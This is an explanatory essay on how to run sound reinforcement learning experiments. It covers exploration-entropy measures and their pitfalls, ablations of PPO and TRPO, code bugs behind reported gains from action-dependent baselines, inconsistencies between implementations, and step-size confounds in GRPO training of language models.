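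Rewarding policy entropy does not reliably produce wide exploration. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, mapped where agents trained with this reward went in a gridworld and found that some stayed in particular regions. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, showed that rewarding entropy can also make learning fail in control tasks that need precise, nearly deterministic actions. In language models, *POPE* (2026) reports that such methods sharply increased entropy but made few hard problems solvable.

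### The effect of a larger bonus

A count-based bonus rewards the agent for doing what it has rarely done before. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) contrasts it with bonuses for outcomes that the agent predicts badly and for states where its actions have a lot of influence. The usual count-based form is the β/√n from the far-room experiment. The square root is justified because the standard error of an average also shrinks as 1/√n, so the bonus falls at the same rate as the uncertainty about the action's average outcome.

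Jordan and colleagues tested whether a larger β raises the entropy of the state-action pairs an agent visits. They used their four-rooms gridworld and set β to 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 5. Some agents had only the bonus, while others also had restarts. They ran 100 trials and recorded both return and entropy.

Visitation entropy was calculated from a moving average of the visit counts, in which each new episode had a weight of 1/1,000. Counts more than 1,000 episodes old still make up 37% of the average. The measure therefore pools visits over many episodes and responds slowly when the agent's behaviour changes. It can also be high because the policy changed between episodes, even if each policy visited few states.

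A larger β correlated with higher entropy for both kinds of agent, strongly at first and more weakly over time. Jordan and colleagues explain that the bonus shrinks with every visit, so the agents should all move towards the best policy, which is deterministic in this environment.

With β = 5, the agents practically ignored the goals until the bonus had shrunk. The bonus for a single new action was as large as the reward at the nearer goal, and the bonuses add up along a route. The table shows what an agent collects on the ten moves to the nearer goal if it repeats the same moves each time. It leaves out discounting and random moves.

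| β | Bonus on first trip | Bonus on 100th trip | Trips until the bonus falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 9 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 1.5 | 225 |
| 5 | 50 | 5 | 2,500 |

With β = 5, the bonus takes 100 trips to fall to the value of the goal. With β = 0.3, the goal is worth more than the bonuses from the first trip. This fits the experiment's other observation, that agents with too small a bonus kept going to the nearer goal and seldom explored further. A good β therefore depends on the size of the rewards, which the agent doesn't know in advance. A benchmark comparison with one hand-tuned β would not have shown this dependence. Jordan and colleagues suggest looking for a way to set β that works for any size of reward.

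The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. The six values of β are unevenly spaced, and β = 5 alone accounts for about three quarters of their variance, so a strong correlation could come almost entirely from that one setting. The paper also shows a separate entropy curve for each β, and these curves are better evidence of whether smaller increases in β have an effect.

The formula would also allow a more demanding prediction than that a larger bonus increases entropy. The number of visits needed to reduce the bonus to a given level grows with the square of β, so doubling β should make the period of high entropy last roughly four times as long. That prediction could easily fail, for example if the agents' slow learning determined the length of this period.

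The experiment also lacks the control that group A needed. Raising β favours rare actions, but it also makes the rewards larger and more variable, which alone could make an agent switch between actions more often. Adding a bonus of the same total size to randomly chosen actions would show how much of the extra entropy comes from rewarding rarity.

### The distance from the best policy

Visiting more states should help an agent learn what to do in them. Jordan and colleagues tested this next step in the causal chain with the value-distance experiment mentioned at the start. The distance was

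$$\lVert v^\pi - v^* \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_s \left(v^\pi(s) - v^*(s)\right)^2}$$

where $v^\pi$ is the value function of the agent's policy and $v^*$ is the best attainable one. Every square counts equally, however rarely the agent visits it. In a grid of 100 squares, an agent that loses 0.5 from every square has a distance of 5, and so does one that loses 5 from a single square. A map of the losses would distinguish these cases.

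The experimenters compared the exploration methods with two versions of the same learning algorithm without a bonus. One always started in the usual place, and the other started each episode in a square chosen uniformly at random. Agents restarted in rarely visited squares did about as well as agents started in uniformly random ones. This suggests that in this environment the restarts helped by giving broad coverage, and that favouring rare squares added little.

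Even the agents with uniformly random starts stayed far from the best value function, so poor coverage and a lingering bonus can't fully explain the gap. The agents had to take a random action 2% of the time, but this doesn't explain the gap either, because the experimenters calculated the best values under the same restriction.

They suggested that part of it may come from the learning step size, which never shrinks and was about 0.083 in this experiment. At that size, an estimate of a noisy quantity keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation about 21% of that of the noise in each new sample. But the distance is computed from the true returns of the agent's policy, so fluctuations in the agent's estimates matter only if they make a worse action look better. Those mistakes are usually small, because actions that are easy to confuse usually have similar values. The explanation would therefore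 hold only if the agent made many small mistakes or the samples were very noisy. An experimenter could test it by gradually reducing the step size and counting the squares where the agent still prefers a worse action.

### When states cannot be counted

A gridworld has few enough states that an experimenter can estimate visitation entropy by counting visits to each one. A robot's joint angles and speeds can take any value, so an agent may never be in exactly the same state twice, and the experimenter has to estimate entropy in another way.

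One method is to divide each quantity into bins. With six quantities and ten bins each, there are a million possible combinations. In a run of 100,000 steps, nearly every step could land in a new combination, giving an entropy close to ln 100,000, or 11.5, for almost any agent. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, note that binning and hashing work worse in continuous control because states rarely recur in the same bin. Wider bins, however, hide any movement within them.

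Even with a reasonable number of bins, a small sample makes the entropy look too low. For $m$ states that are all reachable and $N$ independent visits, the estimate is too low by roughly

$$\frac{m-1}{2N}$$

With 81 squares and 400 visits, the estimated error is 0.1 nats. The real error is usually larger because an agent's successive positions are correlated. A fair comparison uses the same number of visits for each agent.

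Hashing gives each state a short code and counts the codes. Kayal and colleagues used SimHash, which turns an image into a list of numbers, takes several random weighted sums of them and records only the sign of each sum. With $k$ sums there are at most $2^k$ codes. States that differ in important ways can share a code, and irrelevant details can give similar states different codes. Of the methods they tested, a count bonus worked best when the agent received a symbolic description of the grid. With images and SimHash, it did poorly in most environments. They attribute this to the difficulty of representing the important features, though they did not test other representations.

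Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid bins by measuring how far each state is from the most similar states in the sample. Large distances mean that the states are spread out. Joseph and colleagues describe the version in an exploration method called APT, which gives state $h$ a reward of

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert h - h_j \rVert\right)$$

where the $h_j$ are its $k$ nearest neighbours. An average distance of 1 earns 0.69, and an average distance of 0.1 earns about 0.10. But distance depends on the units. If an experimenter switches from metres to centimetres, a distance of 0.1 becomes 10 and the reward rises to 2.4, although the robot has done nothing different. When a neural network supplies the features, its training can change the scale in the same way. Comparisons between agents therefore need one fixed set of features.

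All these methods have difficulty with states that never appeared in the sample. *StateCraft* (2026) examines data from recorded sessions in computer file systems. The data contain 5,615 distinct states, of which 890 appeared once and 530 twice. Chao's estimator, a formula for guessing how many kinds a sample has missed, gives

$$5615 + \frac{890^2}{2 \times 530} \approx 6362$$

so the sample seems to contain about 88% of the states that this way of collecting data could produce. But the sessions reached on average only 9.6% of the folders in their file systems. The estimator can't account for places that the method of exploration almost never reaches. The visits were also very uneven. Their pooled entropy was 6.70 bits (4.64 nats), which corresponds to an even spread over only about 104 states.

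### Noise that looks like exploration

A correct measurement of entropy can still give a misleading picture of exploration. The best-known case is the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent with an exploration bonus finds a source of random images and keeps watching it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains this by distinguishing uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce, from irreducible randomness; many bonuses reward both.

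Suppose one square in the nine-by-nine room contains a screen of ten pixels, each randomly black or white on every step, so the screen can show 1,024 different pictures. If the state includes the picture, an agent that stays at the screen forever has a visitation entropy of up to ln 1,024, or 6.93. An agent that visits all 81 squares equally and sees no screen has a visitation entropy of 4.39. A count-based bonus would also take much longer to fade at the screen, because each picture has its own count.

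Viteri and colleagues constructed an environment in which this preference leads the agent to forgo information. A machine has an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, but doing so switches off a display. If it skips the inspection, the display stays on, showing digits and colours in a random pattern the agent already understands. It hears the alarm in both cases. They proved that if the scoring period is at least 64 steps, every policy that maximizes their count-based bonus skips the inspection. Over 100 steps, an agent that varies its button presses collects about 32 in bonuses with the display on, but only about 20 with it off, because it then sees the same blank observation almost every time.

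They found a similar problem with visitation entropy itself. In their three-state example, every policy with maximum entropy goes to a random state and stays there, learning nothing about how the environment works. In a simplified version, one action is informative because it always leads to the same state in a given environment, but the agent doesn't know beforehand which one. Another action leads to either of two states at random. With γ = 0.9, the starting state has a weight of 0.1 and the final state has 0.9. Pooled over many runs, the random action gives shares of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, for an entropy of 0.95, while the informative action gives 0.1 and 0.9, for an entropy of 0.33. Within any one run, however, both actions give 0.33, so the random action's higher entropy comes entirely from pooling runs that ended in different states.

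Leaving out irrelevant variables helps in simple cases. An experimenter could distinguish states only by the agent's position and whether it holds a key, as long as these variables are chosen before the results are in. Kayal and colleagues measured coverage of positions and of observations separately, because different squares of an empty room can look identical to the agent.

Entropy over positions still treats all positions as equally worth visiting. If group B's agent spread its time evenly over the 32 squares along the walls, its entropy would be ln 32, or 3.47. That is 79% of the maximum for the room, though the agent would never enter the 49 inner squares. Group A should therefore also report how often its agent visits the centre.

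### Whether exploration measures predict success

Recent studies comparing exploration measures with task performance have had mixed results. Kayal and colleagues trained PPO agents with four kinds of extra reward in MiniGrid, a collection of small gridworlds, for 40 million frames with five seeds. With symbolic observations, the count bonus led to the most evenly spread visits and the fastest learning. DIAYN, which rewards an agent for developing behaviours that are easy to tell apart, had the highest coverage in most of the environments but generally the worst return.

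One reason may be that coverage included every position the agent had visited so far, and DIAYN spent its first 25 million frames practising without any task reward. An agent that finds a good route early also has less reason to visit new squares, so its coverage may stay low because it succeeded. Measuring coverage only up to the first time each agent reaches the goal would remove this problem. The maps also showed that DIAYN's visits were uneven and often concentrated in corners.

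Joseph and colleagues compared visitation entropy within episodes with the number of successes for six exploration methods on three MiniGrid tasks, each with and without a source of noise. The agents received no reward for the task itself, so a success meant that an agent happened to complete it while exploring. E3B, which rewards states unlike those seen earlier in the episode, had the highest or nearly the highest entropy in five of the six cases but was among the least successful in all of them. APT also had high entropy, and it had about twice as many successes as the next-best method on one noise-free task, where the agent had to reach objects scattered over a maze. With noise added to that task, APT still had the highest entropy, about 2.75 nats, but almost no successes. The experimenters measured entropy over grid squares only, which excluded the noise, but entropy still didn't predict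 success.

The paper's own method, CIG, was the most successful in the other five cases, with lower entropy than APT or E3B. CIG trains several models of the environment and rewards the agent for going where they disagree, with a deduction for anything that earlier steps in the same planned route would already reveal. Plan2Explore, an older method, uses the same models without the deduction. On one task, CIG had about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore but only modestly higher entropy.

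This is good evidence that broader visits alone don't explain CIG's advantage. It is less direct evidence for Joseph and colleagues' preferred explanation, that CIG's visits are more informative. They measured entropy only in the last tenth of training but counted successes throughout. Success probably also shortens an episode, leaving less time to visit other squares. A stronger test would measure how much each method's data improve the models' predictions.

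Methods like APT reward the agent for something very close to the entropy being measured. High entropy therefore shows that the training worked as intended, but provides little evidence about whether entropy is useful.

Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, tested a coverage measure using a language model that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation. They measured coverage as the share of steps that led to an observation new to that attempt. Among failed attempts at the same task, coverage had a rank correlation of only 0.176 with progress towards the goal. After they controlled for how often the observation changed and how many different actions the model tried, the correlation fell to 0.052, and its confidence interval included zero.

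They also took 246 pairs of failed attempts, one with higher coverage and one with lower in each pair, and let the model continue each attempt for 25 more steps. Eleven of the higher-coverage attempts and eight of the lower-coverage ones succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Even so, coverage was useful as a training signal. When Yang and colleagues rewarded it only in groups where every attempt had failed, success rose from 86.7% to 92.2% with one learning algorithm. Success was 74.2% when they shuffled the coverage scores among the attempts and 77.3% when they used random scores. These controls, which resemble group A's bonus on random squares, show that the improvement did not come from just any extra reward. Yang and colleagues think rewarding coverage discourages actions that change nothing, such as checking the inventory again. But this explanation is uncertain,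 because on a fixed set of recorded actions they could not detect a difference between the preferences learned from coverage and those learned from random scores.

Rewarding coverage all the time was less reliable. With another algorithm, it reduced the success rate from 72.8% to 68.3%. A long, failed attempt can have higher coverage than a short, successful one, so the extra reward may work against the task.

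More exploration sometimes goes with better results. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) reports that demonstrators with some information hidden from them explored more, by both coverage and entropy, and that policies trained to imitate them generalised better. Hiding the information could have changed the demonstrators' behaviour in other ways, so the wider exploration may not be the cause of the better generalisation.

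*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) gives stronger evidence from factory scheduling, where an algorithm learns from recorded schedules. Random schedules contained 7.7 times as many distinct state-action pairs as schedules made by standard rules. The new algorithm's schedules were on average 10.7% longer than the best known after training on the random schedules, and 12.3% longer after training on the rule-based ones. Across these and other datasets, broader coverage was associated with shorter schedules (the rank correlation between coverage and excess length was −0.946). The average quality of the recorded schedules did not correlate significantly with excess length.

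The study proposed that this relationship depends on two conditions, and tested removing them. The first is that each step's reward reflects its real effect on the length of the schedule. The second is that all schedules for a problem take the same number of steps, so even random choices reach the later states. When the experimenters cut recordings short at random, the excess length rose from 11.6% to 39.1% with random data, but only from 11.9% to 27.4% with rule-based data. Using cruder rewards also hurt random data more. The datasets had produced almost equal results before the changes in this smaller experiment, so it shows that random data are more vulnerable but not that they lost a large advantage. It still gives a plausible reason why coverage predicts performance in scheduling but not in a maze where a random agent rarely gets past the first door.

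## Separating the mechanism from the rest of the code

An agent with an exploration bonus may have higher visitation entropy and a higher return because of something else in the program. A new method's implementation often also uses a different network, optimiser or way of scaling rewards. To attribute these gains to the bonus, an experimenter needs to compare two agents that differ only in whether they have it.

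Group A could do this by taking the old agent's code and adding the bonus behind a switch. Both versions, or arms, of the experiment should then get the same number of training steps and the same tuning effort. The arms may still need different settings, because a bonus makes the rewards larger, and a learning rate that suited the old agent may be too high for the new one. It is fairer to try the same list of learning rates in both arms and pick the best for each than to use one rate for both.

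Group A should also check that the program computes what the equations describe. With β = 1, an action that the agent has taken four times should earn a bonus of 0.5. A quick test on a five-square corridor would show whether it does.

### Removing one part at a time

An ablation usually starts from the full method and removes one component at a time, leaving the others in place. This can badly underestimate the importance of components that do the same job. Suppose an agent has two safeguards against diverging value estimates, either of which is enough on its own. The agent scores 100 with both safeguards, 98 with only one, and 20 with neither. The usual ablation would suggest that each safeguard adds only 2 points, even though the two together add 80.

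A real example is PPO, which was designed to improve on an older algorithm, TRPO. Both try to keep each new policy close to the last one, because data from the old policy are of little use for evaluating a very different one. TRPO limits the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. PPO instead uses clipping. It computes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, and once that ratio leaves a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further out doesn't improve the training objective. Many researchers credited clipping for PPO's higher returns.

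Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other changes in the standard PPO code that the original paper had barely mentioned or left out. They include rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. The TRPO programs used for comparison lacked these changes, so the experimenters removed them from PPO and added them to TRPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each combination. These are the average returns on Humanoid, a simulated walking task:

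| | Without the extra changes | With the extra changes |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO's update | 586 | 1,030 |
| PPO's update | 674 | 806 |

With each algorithm set up as people normally ran it, PPO leads TRPO by 220 points (806 to 586). PPO's lead shrinks to 88 points when neither has the extra changes, and TRPO leads by 224 when both have them.

An ablation of PPO alone would have missed most of this. PPO with the extra changes scores 806. Removing them lowers the score by 132 points, while switching to TRPO's update raises it by 224. If these effects were additive, TRPO without the extra changes would score 898, but it scores 586. The 312-point difference is the interaction, since the extra changes add 132 points to PPO's score and 444 to TRPO's.

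On all three tasks, the largest effect of the extra changes exceeded the largest effect of switching the update. Engstrom and colleagues also wrote that the choice of update had no significant effect when the extra changes were held fixed, which seems too strong given the 224-point gap on Humanoid. Part of that gap may come from unequal tuning, since PPO's extra changes came from an existing library, whereas the experimenters searched for the best combination for TRPO.

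"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" tests all 16 combinations of four implementation changes, because testing every combination of all nine would take 512. The experiment used two tasks and five seeds, and the learning rate was tuned separately for each combination. Separate tuning is especially important here because an agent whose learning rate falls during training may need a higher one at the start. Reward scaling, weight initialisation and the falling learning rate were all necessary for the highest returns.

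PPO without clipping scored 831 on Humanoid, slightly above full PPO, but 2,867 on Walker2d, where full PPO scored 3,292. A separate search over the extra changes gave the unclipped agent several other settings that differed from PPO's. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can do well without clipping, but it doesn't isolate what clipping contributes.

Measurements of the policies are more informative about the mechanism. Clipping is supposed to keep the probability ratios within a set range, but the largest ratios regularly went outside it. This can happen because the new and old policies are identical at the start of each update, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step, however large that step is. The KL divergence between successive policies did stay small. It rose during training in plain PPO, while in PPO with the extra changes it peaked about halfway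 and then fell. The extra changes looked like minor details, but they affected the behaviour that clipping was meant to control.

### The claim about action-dependent baselines

The next case concerns methods that did score higher, but not for the reason their inventors gave. They belong to the same family as PPO and TRPO, called policy gradient methods. These methods adjust the policy's parameters after each sampled action by an amount proportional to

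$$\hat g = \hat A\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the direction that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$, and $\hat A$ estimates how well things went after the agent took that action.

These estimates are very noisy. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, and one parameter controls its preference. The first action returns 101 and the second 99. The direction term is 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second, so the gradient samples are 50.5 and −49.5. Their average, 0.5, correctly favours the first action, but half the samples have the wrong sign.

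The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return in that state. With a baseline of 100, both samples become 0.5. The average doesn't change because the direction terms average to zero, so anything that depends only on the state cancels out.

In 2017 and 2018, four papers extended the baseline to depend on the action as well. Subtracting such a baseline, $\phi(s,a)$, does change the average gradient, so the method has to add a correction:

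$$\hat g = \left(\hat A - \phi(s,a)\right) \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_a[\phi(s,a)]$$

The papers reported promising results. The usual explanation was that these baselines greatly reduced the variance of the gradient without adding bias (moving its average away from the correct value).

### Splitting the variance

Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this explanation by splitting the variance according to its source:

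$$\Sigma = \Sigma_\tau + \Sigma_a + \Sigma_s$$

$$\Sigma_\tau = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{\tau}\left(\hat A\, \nabla \log \pi\right)\right]$$

$$\Sigma_a = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{a}\left((\bar A(s,a) - \phi(s,a))\, \nabla \log \pi\right)\right]$$

$$\Sigma_s = \mathrm{Var}_{s}\left(\mathbb{E}_{a}\left[\bar A(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi\right]\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory that follows the action, and $\bar A(s,a)$ is the average of $\hat A$ over $\tau$. $\Sigma_\tau$ arises because the agent sees only one continuation after each action, $\Sigma_a$ because it tries only one action in each state, and $\Sigma_s$ because it visits a limited number of states.

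The baseline can change only $\Sigma_a$. In $\Sigma_\tau$ the state and action are fixed, so the baseline is a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the variance. In the two-action example, suppose luck after the action moves each return up or down by 10. The gradient samples become 5.5 and −4.5, and no baseline that depends only on the state and action can remove this noise. In $\Sigma_s$, averaging over the actions makes the baseline and its correction cancel.

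A perfect action-dependent baseline has $\phi(s,a) = \bar A(s,a)$ and reduces $\Sigma_a$ to zero. It can therefore lower the variance by at most the amount of $\Sigma_a$ that remains with an ordinary state baseline. If that amount is 4 and the other two parts of the variance add up to 96, the reduction is at most 4%.

Tucker and colleagues first measured the parts of the variance in a linear-quadratic-Gaussian task, a standard type of control problem for which the variances can be computed almost exactly. In each 100-step episode, a point has to move to the centre of a plane and stay there. The state baseline greatly reduced $\Sigma_a$, and what remained was much smaller than $\Sigma_\tau$, so an action-dependent baseline could have reduced the variance very little further.

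Humanoid and HalfCheetah have no such formulas, so the experimenters took a state from the agent's experience, chose an action and ran two independent continuations. Any difference between the two must come from later events, so these differences give an estimate of $\Sigma_\tau$. Trying other actions in the same state gives an estimate of $\Sigma_a$.

When $\hat A$ was the full discounted return, $\Sigma_\tau$ was again much larger than the remaining $\Sigma_a$ on Humanoid. But generalized advantage estimation, a common technique that replaces part of the sampled return with predicted values, reduced $\Sigma_\tau$ enough that a perfect action-dependent baseline would have noticeably lowered the total variance.

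But a real agent has to learn its baseline. On both Humanoid and HalfCheetah, the learned action-dependent baseline left about as much variance as the learned state baseline. With generalized advantage estimation, neither left noticeably less variance than using no additional baseline. The new baselines therefore didn't reduce the variance, which was supposed to be the first step in the causal chain.

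### What the programs actually did

This left the better scores unexplained, so Tucker and colleagues examined the published code for three of the methods. The code for the fourth was not yet available.

The first method, Q-Prop, divided the main term of its gradient by a standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ but left the correction term alone. Suppose the main term averages 2 and the correction 3, so the correct gradient is 5. If $\hat\sigma$ is 10, the program computes 0.2 + 3 = 3.2, and the correction supplies 94% of the total instead of 60%. In a network with many parameters, this also changes the gradient's direction. Dividing both terms by 10 would give 0.5, a smaller step in the correct direction.

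Tucker and colleagues made this repair and compared both versions with TRPO over ten seeds. On Humanoid and HalfCheetah, the original Q-Prop program beat TRPO, but the repaired one did only about as well. All three did about equally well on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task. The gain on the harder tasks therefore depended on the bias that the method was supposed to avoid.

The paper on another method, Stein control variates, reported variance reductions of up to a millionfold. Its code did not train the value function well, which left a large error that almost any baseline could remove. When Tucker and colleagues added an ordinary state baseline, the variance fell by a comparable amount.

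The same program also fitted its baseline to a batch of data before using that batch to compute the gradient. A flexible network could then memorise the batch and subtract the information the agent should have learned from. With the order corrected, the action-dependent baseline did no better than a state baseline. The original, biased version did best on Humanoid but was unstable on HalfCheetah.

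Because of a bug in the code for the third method, LAX, the experimenters measured the variance of a gradient estimate that neither of the compared methods used. A separate bug made LAX compute $\hat A$ differently from the agent it was compared with. After fixing both bugs, Tucker and colleagues found no improvement over a state baseline.

An engineer might still prefer the biased version of Q-Prop, since it scored higher. But someone trying to improve it by reducing variance further would be working on the wrong problem. A better one would be reducing the errors in the learned value functions, which, according to the measurements, added far more variance than a perfect action-dependent baseline would have removed.

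One source of these errors was that the tasks end after a fixed number of steps, which most value functions ignored. Tucker and colleagues had the network predict an average future reward, $\hat r(s)$, and multiplied it by the discounted time left:

$$\text{predicted value} = D_t\,\hat r(s_t) + c(s_t), \qquad D_t = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-t}$$

Here $T$ is the last step of the episode, $D_t$ is the discounted time left and $c$ is a learned adjustment for each state. With γ = 0.99, $D_t$ is almost 100 when 1,000 steps remain but about 9.6 when ten remain. In a comparison with five seeds, this change improved on TRPO with either kind of baseline on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid.

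Action-dependent baselines could still be useful in some tasks. Tucker and colleagues expect $\Sigma_a$ to be larger in tasks where a single action can decide the outcome, such as walking beside a cliff. A researcher can use the variance split to check for this before building such a baseline.

Jordan's slides for a talk, *Scientific Experimentation for Reinforcement Learning*, use this study as the main example of a good experiment. Jordan asks reviewers to reject papers that don't check whether their design choices behaved as intended, and to reject papers that contain only benchmark comparisons. Following the first rule would have revealed the problem with these baselines. The second seems too strict for a paper that claims only a higher score.

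### Exploration bonuses on one agent

Researchers had also credited exploration bonuses with gains that may have come from other parts of the agent. They had tested different bonuses on different agents and games, and for different lengths of time. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared several bonuses on the same Rainbow agent, training every agent for 200 million frames with five seeds per method.

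Some of the bonuses were based on counts and others on prediction errors. For comparison, the experimenters also tested an agent with no bonus that explored only through occasional random actions, and NoisyNets, which adds adjustable noise to the network's weights instead of giving a bonus.

The bonuses were tuned on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards that exploration researchers often use. Random exploration did poorly, while the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points. A count-based bonus from 2016 reached about 5,000, matching more recent bonuses. All the methods scored higher than in their original papers, mostly because those papers had used weaker agents. Comparing a new paper's score with an older paper's would therefore have credited the new bonus with some of the improvement that came from the agent.

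The gains did not carry over to other games. On five of the six games that researchers considered hard to explore, the bonuses did about as well as random exploration. On Gravitar, random exploration was clearly better than the other methods. In tests on games where exploration is easy, the count-based bonuses lowered scores on all but Seaquest, and the prediction-based bonuses matched random exploration.

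Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that earlier progress on the hard games came from stronger learning algorithms, not from the bonuses. Their experiment supports this but doesn't test it directly, because every agent used Rainbow. A direct test would run the original DQN and Rainbow, each with and without a bonus. If they are right, switching to Rainbow should raise scores on these games even without a bonus, and adding a bonus should make little difference to either agent.

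The results also depend on what the experimenters held fixed. They kept Rainbow's original settings, which earlier researchers had chosen without these bonuses, and did not retune the bonuses for the other games. They also tested random network distillation without the other techniques that had been critical to its original performance. This was a sensible way to isolate the bonus, but the bonus may work well only with those techniques. The method's developers had also trained for much longer. The study therefore shows how much each bonus adds to one particular agent in 200 million frames, not the most it could achieve.

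### Programs that share a name

Holding the base agent fixed is difficult because two implementations of the same algorithm can behave very differently. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared five widely used PPO implementations on 56 Atari games, running each one five times per game with the same published settings. Three of them beat the human reference score in half of their runs, while the other two did so in fewer than 15%.

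Even the best three programs differed significantly in nine games. On Atlantis, the original PPO program averaged about 2.1 million points and the other two about 0.9 million. Hundal and colleagues read the code and found three differences that might explain this. The original program allowed longer episodes because it used an older software library. The programs also differed in how they limited the size of gradients and whether they averaged gradients across processes.

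They tested each suspected cause separately. The discrepancies remained when they turned off the gradient limits in all three programs, or the averaging in the one that used it. When they gave all the programs the same maximum episode length, the original program's average on Atlantis fell to about 0.85 million and the significant differences disappeared in three of the nine games. These tests are much better evidence than a suspicious line of code, because all three suspected causes had looked plausible.

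The other six games still differed, which Hundal and colleagues take as a hint of further inconsistencies. The evidence is convincing for Chopper Command, where the original program scored about 900 and the others at least 5,500. The remaining five are less certain, because they tested 56 games at the 5% level, which would produce about three significant differences by chance even if the programs were identical.

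Hundal and colleagues also used a different DDPG program to repeat part of an earlier study that had recommended settings for DDPG. Two of the three recommendations they checked no longer held. The earlier study had found one network size and one reward scale clearly best, but with the new program other values did about equally well. With only five runs per setting, they could have missed real differences, so this is weaker evidence than the PPO comparison. Still, a recommended setting may apply to only one program. They found 23 papers that had treated different programs for an algorithm as interchangeable.

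Using one program throughout doesn't help if that program computes the wrong thing. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found an example in software for training language models. Such training often includes a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

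A program can estimate this by sampling an answer $y$ from the model and computing the logarithm. Many programs then differentiate that estimate automatically. But changing the model also changes which answers it samples, and this method ignores that effect.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the reference model gives each 0.5, and one parameter controls the choice. The correct gradient of the penalty is 0.22. Differentiating the simple estimate gives 0.2 for the first answer and −0.8 for the second, which average to 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The program would report a sensible value for the penalty, but the penalty would only add noise to training. Differentiating a popular alternative estimate gives an average of 0.3, which is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi)$, the penalty with the two models swapped.

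The simple version of the penalty doesn't work even when it is switched on, so an experimenter who switched it off and saw no change in the results might conclude, without evidence, that staying close to the reference model is unimportant.

When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems, the swapped penalty and the correct one gave similar results, probably because the model stayed close to its reference. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that was very different from it at the start. The correct penalty steadily reduced the divergence between the two models, while the swapped one made little progress.

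### Gains that may come from larger steps

A change to the training objective often changes the size of the gradient too. A difference in performance could then come from the learning rate suiting one version better than the other, and testing both versions at the same single rate can't rule this out.

GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models to reason, has this problem. It samples a group of answers to each question and scores each answer as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight answers are correct, the wrong one scores −0.875/0.331, or about −2.6. If four are correct, each wrong answer scores −1.

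Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, suspected that this division destabilises training when nearly all the answers to a question get the same reward. Published papers gave conflicting advice about it and had used different models, data and software, so the team tested several such techniques one at a time in a single program, on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Removing the division made training more stable and effective on easy questions, as they expected. They also found another interaction, between the starting model and a technique that gives every word equal weight instead of every answer. The technique helped models fresh from pretraining but did little for models that had already been through further training.

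But their description of the set-up gives only one learning rate, 10⁻⁶. Removing the division also makes the scores smaller, by a factor of three in the first example above and two in the second. Training might have become more stable just because the updates were smaller. Trying several learning rates with and without the division would show whether the division does more than change the size of the updates.

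*Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) explicitly attributes a gain to larger steps. Zhai and Wang used GRPO to train a language-model agent on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with eight attempts at each task. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Their method compares the attempts after ten actions and, if they are nearly identical, stops them and drops the group.

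Over four seeds, this reduced training time by 10.7%, with a saving in every run. Success on 50 unseen tasks was 2.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Zhai and Wang explain this second gain by how GRPO averages the gradient. Groups with zero scores add nothing to the sum but still count in the divisor. Their method reduced the share of attempts in these groups from about 40% to 28%, so the gradient should grow by a factor of 0.72/0.60, or 1.2, and they measured a factor of 1.16.

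That is good evidence that dropping groups makes the gradient larger, but not that the larger gradient improved success. Zhai and Wang suggest that raising the learning rate by a factor of 1.16 would roughly reproduce the gain, but they report no run of ordinary GRPO with the higher rate. A second stopping rule raised the gradient by 47% and success by 8 points, but they ran it with only one seed, so it adds little evidence.

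The optimiser makes the explanation more doubtful. The experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Multiplying every gradient by 1.16 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 1.16, so the step hardly changes. The method's effect on the gradient varies from one update to the next, and Adam wouldn't cancel that variation. But a gradient that is 16% larger on average doesn't imply steps that are 16% larger, and the paper reports measurements only of the gradient.

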